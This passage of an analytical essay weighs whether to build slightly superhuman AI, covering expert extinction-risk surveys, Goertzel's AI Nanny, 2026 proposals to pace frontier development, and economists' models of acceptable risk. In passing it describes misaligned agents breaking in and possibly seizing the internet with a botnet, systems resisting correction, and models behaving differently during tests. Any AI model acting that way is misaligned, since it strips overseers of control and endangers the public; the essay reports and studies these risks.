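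The median doubled, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a small shift in answers could bring the median back down. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. It was also close to 18% in an older and much smaller survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups how likely human-level AI, once it existed, was to end in existential catastrophe, and 170 of 549 people replied. The group means ranged from 6% among Greek AI researchers to 24% among people at conferences on general AI, with 8% among the most-cited authors.

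Individual estimates differ more than the averages do. LeCun is near the bottom of the range because he considers catastrophic risks manageable. According to International Business Times, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% for the same period. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech article on a series of interviews, cites estimates of at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who finds that number absurdly high, and about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome, and he and Yudkowsky are close to certain of it if somebody builds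 superintelligence with present methods.

### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, because there are none. Hinton said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and AI Impacts asks readers to treat its respondents' answers as rough estimates.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, the median answer to the general question, about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment, was 5%. The median was 10% for a version that asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the general one, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two versions, but with random groups of this size the order should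 not have reversed. The format of the answer can matter far more. In another 2023 survey, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the polls to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts has a good reply. Its invitation does not mention risk, about 95% of those who start the survey finish it, and in 2023 people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. But if people who have thought little about the subject give the same answer as the rest, the median may reflect a common guess more than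 expertise.

Other samples are clearly unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a near-identical question. The people who interviewed Nanda and Irving found their subjects through their own contacts and acknowledge that the sample is not representative. AI Impacts probably surveys too few researchers from the leading companies, because they now publish less.

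People who agree on a figure may not have reached it independently. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls and other human writing, so their answers add nothing to the evidence. People who read the same polls may echo them too.

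Some larger figures in the news are for much smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, where a catastrophe can mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more relevant poll of 103 researchers, in which 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, though this does not tell us what probability they would give.

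Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure the x in Bostrom's formula, the chance of catastrophe if somebody launches the machine now. AI Impacts asks about all future AI advances, including futures in which nobody builds such a machine or developers first spend decades on safety. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds it, and that all the danger comes from it, would answer 10% in the survey if they put the risk of a launch at 20%. The surveys do show that a fair number of people in the field take extinction seriously, but they can't settle whether the risk is 5% or 50%. The arguments about deception and recoverable mistakes are a better guide to that.

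### How the estimate decides the verdict

Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk above even Bostrom's highest threshold, so life expectancy alone is enough reason for them to reject building now. They don't give a percentage, so the table uses 99% for their position and compares it with lower estimates. The table shows how many years of life people now alive could expect on average, using Bostrom's hazard rates. The last column assumes that rejuvenation arrives 20 years after a successful launch.

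| Chance of catastrophe | Years, no discounting | Years, 3% discount rate | Years, 3% discount rate and rejuvenation after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine never built | 40 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 5% | 1,330 | 30.9 | 21.8 |
| 10% | 1,260 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| 50% | 700 | 16.3 | 11.5 |
| 99% | 14 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Building is worse than never building in every column at a 99% risk, and better in every column at 10%, the AI researchers' latest median. At Irving's 50%, the answer depends on whether later years count for less. Without discounting, a change of two percentage points in the risk can reverse the answer, since people can expect 28 years at 98% and 56 years at 96%.

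To put the risk above 97%, a reader has to be about 99% sure of each step in the argument, or believe that there are other routes to catastrophe if one fails. The three steps are that the aims come out wrong, the system resists correction, and there is no second try, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones hold. At 80% each, the risk is 51%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%, not far from the survey median.

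Yudkowsky and Soares need to be much less certain of disaster if the alternative is a careful launch later, which is the comparison they want. Suppose the risk is 50% now and 20 years of safety work would cut it to 10%. Waiting would then give people now alive an average of about 780 years of life, compared with 700 from building at once, even though in Bostrom's model almost 40% of them would die during the wait.

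## The case for building it only up to a limit

Some people want the slightly superhuman machine but not the far more intelligent ones that might follow it. They hope to get many of the benefits at much less risk. Their proposals limit how intelligent AI systems become, how fast they improve, or how much of their own development they direct.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a "mildly superhuman" system to protect people from dangerous technology, including stronger AI, until they had worked out how to build that stronger AI well. The system would then give up its role, as a human nanny eventually does.

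The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, access to surveillance systems worldwide, and control of a huge number of robots. Its designers would explicitly program it to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything most people would firmly oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals.

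Goertzel calls this idea odious, as he does government, but thinks people may need both. He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets small groups do more damage with less money and skill, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman system that reliably turned out well. A permanent halt would avoid the danger too, but he considers it undesirable. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents the Nanny as one way Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ might never happen, since its makers could design it to prevent that step forever.

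The medical goals matter a great deal to people now alive. In Bostrom's model, more than 99% of them would die within 200 years at the present death rate, compared with about 13% at the rate he expects after a successful launch. Goertzel tells impatient readers that they can wait because a working Nanny would keep them alive, but that would require a mildly superhuman system to be able to end ageing.

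"Mildly" also understates what he describes. He suggests that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, in which case people could hardly follow its reasoning. His plan depends on a lead of roughly that size. When critics ask how the Nanny would spot someone building a smarter rival, he tells them to imagine a bright person supervising a room full of chimps. A machine only slightly ahead of the best scientists might miss what a few of them were doing, although its speed and cameras would help. A Nanny that people could understand may therefore be too weak to do its job.

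The most serious objection is that the Nanny must itself be aligned, even though it is meant to give people more time to work out alignment. GreaterWrong's entry on the idea cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued in 2012 that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel replies that the Nanny's task is easier because it does not have to preserve its goals while rewriting itself into something vastly more intelligent. That difference is real, but the designers would still have to give the Nanny the right goals before putting it in charge of the world's robots, and Goertzel admits that nobody has a perfect way to specify them.

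Goertzel expected the first advanced systems to have explicit goals that engineers could set, and conceded that the problem would be harder in a system whose designers barely understood how it worked. Today's systems are much closer to the second kind. The system he proposes would also resist having its goals changed, a trait that Yudkowsky and Soares fear will appear by accident. His only answer to the objection that this could make a fatal flaw discovered after launch impossible to correct is "Oops."

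Whoever controlled the Nanny would control the world. Goertzel says that either governments would have to cooperate unusually closely to set it up, or one party would have to install it without everyone else's permission. The developers could also secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that they would have a reason not to, since rivals who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. His better reply is that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk. Yet he rejects voluntary limits on technology because not all countries would go along with them. If governments could cooperate well enough to build a trustworthy Nanny, they might be able to enforce a limit on AI without one.

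### Slowing the frontier

The proposals of 2026 leave that job to governments and companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement on automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that this research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace.

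This is a modest request. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want mechanisms ready for later use and do not call for a slowdown now. People who disagree about whether to slow down could therefore sign the same letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea of pacing and that Meta declined to comment. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google told them only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

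Amodei soon went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

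He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

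His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also suggests checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain level of ability could not advance further without evidence that it was safe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips from China and make American models harder to steal or copy, so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown.

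On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes this as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

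None of this sets a maximum level of intelligence. Amodei considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and would keep going as long as he believed that companies could build AI safely. He also objects to asking whether AI is worth the risk as if the odds were fixed, because developers' choices change them. He is right, and Bostrom's models of delay also assume this. But somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, and Amodei says only that good choices can make it "very small". ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna asked him for his own probability of doom.

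The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for his proposal, and that Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

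Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Of these proposals, the bill comes closest to allowing a limited system while banning more capable ones, though it might also ban a slightly superhuman system, depending on how the law defined superintelligence.

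### Who directs the research

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, would limit control instead of speed. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he separates weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball says this has never happened, even with human brains, since parents do not design better brains for their children.

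He wants laws everywhere against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. He does not want to ban weak recursion, though he accepts that it could produce faster progress and more dangerous systems within about a year. He argues that the same abilities that make AI dangerous in biology could lead to new medicines, and that companies already depend on AI to monitor their agents, improve security and study how models work. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks, he asked who had specified the tasks. He suspects it was mostly people, and he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion at Anthropic or OpenAI. The ban he favours would therefore leave his employer's present methods legal.

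Ball's distinction is useful because self-improvement can be fast without being out of human control. But many cases fall between his two kinds. Suppose researchers tell a group of AI agents to make the next model better at biology, and the agents choose the experiments, write the code, train the model and send back a two-page summary. The researchers set the task but may have no way to judge how the agents did it. Ball would presumably object, because he says that humans must be in control in fact as well as in name. A regulator would then have to measure how much the researchers understood, which is harder than finding out who gave the order.

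A ban on strong recursion also sets no limit on intelligence. At the 10% gain per generation in Chalmers's example, the 25th successor would be nearly 11 times as intelligent as the first machine. People could approve every successor and still end up with a machine they could not understand, and their approval would mean less each time.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has a similar worry. In a 22 November 2026 statement quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that models are already intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field and lack only specialised know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". He finds it hard to imagine humans controlling "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence 1,000 times as smart and capable as they are. He argues that people should not accept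 a "handover" of society to AI and should build technology that gives everyone more power over their own lives.

Wang also calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safe. Clune gives much the same assumption as a reason for working on self-improving AI. But Wang does not say where AI companies should stop, and a slightly superhuman machine is very different from one 1,000 times as capable as a person. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a second post by Wang, which says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called on all AI companies, including his own, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to customers instead of self-improvement. That would slow self-improvement at first, but if total computing power grows rapidly, a small share of it grows too. Will Fithian,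 a statistics professor at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that governments should make it do so. Common Dreams reports that Fithian wants an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a negotiated international agreement with China.

### Could anyone find the limit and keep to it?

These proposals work only if people can tell when to stop. Haggstrom compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow down to about 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Haggstrom, 2026). Amodei could answer that tests and outside evaluators make the dangers easier to see, and that slower development gives them time to do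 so. He also promises to stop if he ever concludes that AI cannot be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out in time.

A limit on general intelligence would be especially hard to recognise because AI systems are so uneven. They can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at most freelance jobs. A system slightly better than the most capable people at most intellectual work would probably be far better than them at some of it, perhaps including breaking into computers. Checkpoints for particular dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but developers find out what a model can do only after training it. The first model to exceed a limit would therefore exist before anyone knew it had. It might also behave differently during tests, a danger Amodei himself acknowledges.

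Agreeing on a limit looks harder still. Ball wants to permit the self-improvement that Khanna wants to ban, and the American and Chinese reactions to Amodei both treat a slowdown as a way to lose a race. Amodei also warns that governments might secretly break an agreement. Even his supporters may mean different things by a slowdown. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers might prevent misuse, but the company could still use it to build a better one.

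A company can also obey a limit without slowing down much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's waiting period into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait for each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, but this explanation is convincing. Both delays are well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Checkpoints could cause longer delays, since a model that failed one would have to wait until its makers could show it was safe.

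Enforcement depends on outsiders seeing what happens inside the companies. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that the proposed risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. Congressman Ted Lieu asked Amodei whether he would certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents, now and in the future.

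The more good the limited machine had done, the weaker the pressure to break the limit would be. Suppose it raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 60, and a stronger machine could raise it to 1,400. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive then would still gain from launching the stronger machine at any risk of catastrophe below about 96%, or below 34% if they discounted later years at 3% a year. If the limited machine had already given them the 1,400 years, and a stronger one would make life 10% better but no longer, launching it would be worth a risk of at most 9%.

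## How economists weigh faster growth against extinction

Bostrom's thresholds depend mainly on how much longer people would live. But a slightly superhuman machine might make people much richer while doing little about ageing, so it also matters how much risk wealth alone would justify. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024; working paper 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that the acceptable risk of extinction could be anywhere from about one in three to about one in fifty, depending on how quickly extra wealth stops making life better.

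### What money adds to a year of life

Jones gives each year of a person's life a value, or utility, of

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is consumption, meaning the goods and services the person uses that year. Being dead has a value of zero. The curvature γ determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the formula changes to u(c) = ū + log c, known as log utility, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If γ is more than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can approach ū but never exceed it.

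The constant ū reflects how much people value being alive. In standard American estimates, a year of life is worth around $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones chooses ū to match that ratio, so ū is 6 with log utility, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. The table shows what his formula then implies for people at different levels of wealth.

| Consumption per person | Utility, γ = 1 (log) | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
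|---|---|---|---|
| US average today | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With a γ of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited consumption could provide. With log utility, well-being has no upper limit, but doubling the value of a year of life would take about 400 times today's consumption.

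Bostrom also uses the letter γ, but his curvature applies to years of life. It describes how much a person gains from living 80 more years instead of 40, while Jones's describes how much they gain from consuming $80,000 a year instead of $40,000. Someone could care very little about a second car and still value their 500th year as much as their 50th. Bostrom often assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Under Jones's formula, no amount of wealth could achieve that with a γ of 2 or 3, so the improvement would have to come from better health or something else that people can't buy today.

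### The gamble

Suppose that AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, but that there is a one-time chance x that it kills everyone at the start. Jones imagines a planner who adds up the utility of everybody alive in each future year, giving later years less weight. If U₀ is the total without the AI and U₁ the total after a successful launch, the planner should accept the gamble when

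(1 − x) × U₁ > U₀,

so the acceptable-risk threshold is 1 − U₀ / U₁.

He assumes a death rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and a discount rate of 1% after allowing for births. Together they reduce the weight of the future by 2% a year. With a γ of 2, people with unlimited wealth from the start would get a utility of 7 every year, for a total of 7/0.02, or 350. People with ordinary wealth get less, but the shortfall shrinks as they get richer. Without the AI, growth is 2% and the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25. With it, growth is 10% and the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3. The future is therefore worth 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it, and the threshold is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

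Growth five times as fast makes the future only about 5% better, while extinction would destroy all of it. With log utility, the same growth makes the future more than 50% better, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of about 35%. In Jones's full results below, a γ of 1.01 stands for log utility, and the columns with unlimited wealth describe an economic singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

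| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Slides for a July 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, give the acceptable extinction risk, if AI does not lengthen lives, as 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The second figure is slightly too low for a γ of 2. The 33% comes from a simpler version of the model, in which the planner decides how long to run the AI. Each year of running it brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, so the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With log utility, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the accumulated risk is 33%. With a γ of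 2, it happens after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4%.

Much therefore depends on γ. Most economists who use this formula choose values of at least 1, and Jones thinks log utility (γ = 1) gives an unappealing answer for a singularity, since a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value, Jones's formula gives a risk threshold of about 10% for the jump to 10% growth. But researchers measure γ from choices about familiar sums of money, and nobody has observed how people value being 50 times as rich.

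The ceiling on utility may also be too low. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that new products change what money can buy. A thousand years ago, somebody with unlimited wealth could not buy antibiotics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the threshold for a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 17%. This is a good reason not to treat the 2% and 5% figures as firm upper limits, although much of such a rise would come from medicines, and Jones deals with longer life separately.

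Poor people should also be willing to accept more risk than rich people. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 10% risk for the faster growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 2.4%. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that people in poorer countries might therefore be more willing to take the risk. These figures assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If most of the new wealth went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would have much less reason to accept the risk.

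### Longer life

Halving the death rate raises the threshold from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". People in his model don't care whether they die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe, so a lower risk of one can make up for a higher risk of the other. Consuming ten times as much as today adds little to a year that is already good, whereas an extra year of life adds a whole good year.

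Almost all of this increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, the threshold for a γ of 2 would still be 26%. With Bostrom's much larger fall in mortality, from 2.5% a year to about 0.07%, Jones's formula gives a threshold of 72%. Jones and Bostrom disagree mostly because they assume different benefits. Even strongly diminishing returns to consumption do little to reduce the value of a very long life.

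For a machine only slightly better than human scientists, the medical benefits therefore matter more than the economic ones. Halving the death rate in Jones's model would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, far more than curing cancer and heart disease alone is likely to achieve. If AI reduced the death rate only from 1% to 0.9% and raised growth to 10%, the threshold for a γ of 2 would be about 10%.

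### Growth without AI, and time for safety

In the version of the model where the planner chooses how long to run the AI, the economy stops growing once the AI is turned off. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, assumes instead that it keeps growing at the 2% people could expect without AI. This shortens the best running time, because people who will get richer anyway gain less from the AI and have a better future to lose. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With a γ of 2 and a discount rate between 2% and 4%, the planner would never turn the AI on.

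Houlden finds that ordinary growth matters much less if AI would raise growth to 30%. He also uses that rate to study a six-month pause for safety work. If the pause lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95%, it would be worthwhile only if curvature and the discount rate were both low. If it lowered the risk to 0.9%, low curvature would be enough. In the best case, the pause increased the value of the future by 3.27%, and where it did harm, the losses were around 0.4%. A pause does harm in this model by delaying wealth, so a planner who discounts heavily is less willing to wait.

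Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, five years would cut a 1% yearly risk to 0.6%, and thirteen years would cut it to 0.27%. His original results suggested that a planner with high curvature should usually not pause at all. But in August 2025 he added a correction, because his program had found local optima instead of global ones. Such a search can stop at no pause because a short pause is worse, and miss a long pause that is better than either. With the corrected program, some pause is best in more cases than before, so the original table is not reliable evidence against pausing.

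Even the corrected version assumes that safety improves at a fixed rate whenever AI development stops. Houlden acknowledges that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety during it.

### What safety is worth paying for

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build the AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

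American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of output each year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and Jones adjusts this figure for how effectively spending reduces it.

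Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Counting only people now alive, the best spending level is 15.8% of output a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the best level was 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, and zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

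The 15.8% looks far too high by Jones's own figures. Over ten years it would cost each person about $134,000, but lowering their risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the value of the lives saved with one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years. If so, the simulations also overstate the best level of spending.

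Jones's more modest conclusion, that spending 1% of output a year to reduce the risk could be justified, is easier to support. The spending would cost $8,500 per person over a decade, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, and less than a hundredth if it is 10%. This seems a reasonable bet, but it depends on how effective such spending would be, which Jones lists as an open question.

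### When a misaligned system would leave people alive

Jones assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions this by asking what a misaligned system would gain from killing everyone. His example is a system that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy it or steal it.

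The system would do better by trading than by stealing if a government could punish theft severely enough, and if people lost less by punishing it than by putting up with it. A system too strong to punish might still have equally powerful rivals. People could then move to the territory of whichever system took least, and one that took everything would soon have nobody left to take from.

Thompson also considers a single system that people can neither punish nor escape. Suppose that it gets 100 tonnes of zinc this year if it takes everything, and 10 tonnes a year afterwards, because people have little reason or ability to produce more. If it takes a moderate share, it gets 40 tonnes every year. Let δ be the weight it gives to next year's zinc compared with this year's. In his model it does better by taking the moderate share if

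δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

which means that δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects such a system to be patient, because a program with backup copies has no natural lifespan. He compares it to an autocrat who taxes his subjects and keeps them productive for his own benefit.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the system gets only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing no more than they need to survive, leaving hardly anything to steal. The system would then have to pay in advance for any zinc it wanted people to produce. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the system nor leave, and the system gives little weight to the future. He therefore warns against a proposal by some safety researchers to give AI systems only short-term aims, which would give a powerful system less reason to spare people.

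The argument depends on people being worth more to the system alive than dead. If robots on the same land could produce 50 tonnes a year, the system would do better to take everything, however patient it was. Thompson replies that even a system better at everything would gain by leaving routine work to people and using its own computing power for harder problems. But people also use land, energy and food, and he doesn't show that their work would be worth more to the system than those resources. His case is stronger for a slightly superhuman machine, which would probably need people to run mines and power stations for some time, though self-improvement could end that need.

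Living under an autocratic machine forever would still be a catastrophe, but Bostrom also notes that a higher risk can be worth taking if failure would leave people alive. If people kept half the value of their present prospects after a failed launch, Jones's threshold for a γ of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 9.3%.

### Who takes the gamble, and what they assume about it

Companies and governments, rather than a single planner, decide whether to build the machine, and *The AI Dilemma* doesn't model competition between them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared risk of extinction does not slow a race between competitors. Suppose that a launch by either of two companies carries a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that the first to launch earns $100 billion and the other $10 billion. If one of them is going to launch anyway, the other faces the same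 20% risk if it waits, but earns less. Each therefore does better by going first, even if the risk were 60%. The reasoning fails if each company can trust the other to hold back, which is why the proposals for a common pace matter.

In the SIEPR interview, Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. An entrepreneur with log utility would accept a 35% chance of extinction for growth that a customer with a γ of 3 would refuse at a 2% chance, yet both would face the same danger. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the money on safety research, which would make companies pay for some of the risk they impose on others.

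Another criticism concerns how the planner weighs lives. *The AI Dilemma* includes future people, but at its main discount rate, everyone alive 200 years from now together counts for less than 2% as much as the present population. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution. For a γ of 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings unlimited wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too.

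How the planner values population matters almost as much. harsimony supposes that AI brings a singularity and doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable extinction risk is then 52% if every additional person counts equally, and 8% under one formula that counts additional people for less. If population grew even faster, counting everyone equally would justify almost any risk, and a society that kept taking such risks would eventually go extinct. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more generally that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good.

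The most serious gap is the lack of a reliable estimate of the risk. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", but the results depend heavily on which one is used. When the planner can choose how long to run the AI, with log utility it runs for 40 years at 1% and is never turned on at 2%. Jones also suspects that large benefits and large dangers go together, since an AI that could transform the economy may also be able to kill everyone. If an AI raised growth to only 4% and did nothing for life expectancy, the threshold for acceptable risk would be about 12% with log utility, 2.5% with a γ of 2 and 1% with a γ of 3.

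## Whether speed and numbers make a near-human mind dangerous

The risk from a slightly superhuman machine depends on what it could do to people who tried to stop it. One person slightly cleverer than any living scientist would be no threat to humanity. She would need sleep, money and helpers, and the police could arrest her. Unlike her, the machine could think much faster than its opponents and run as thousands of copies.

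### The argument from speed

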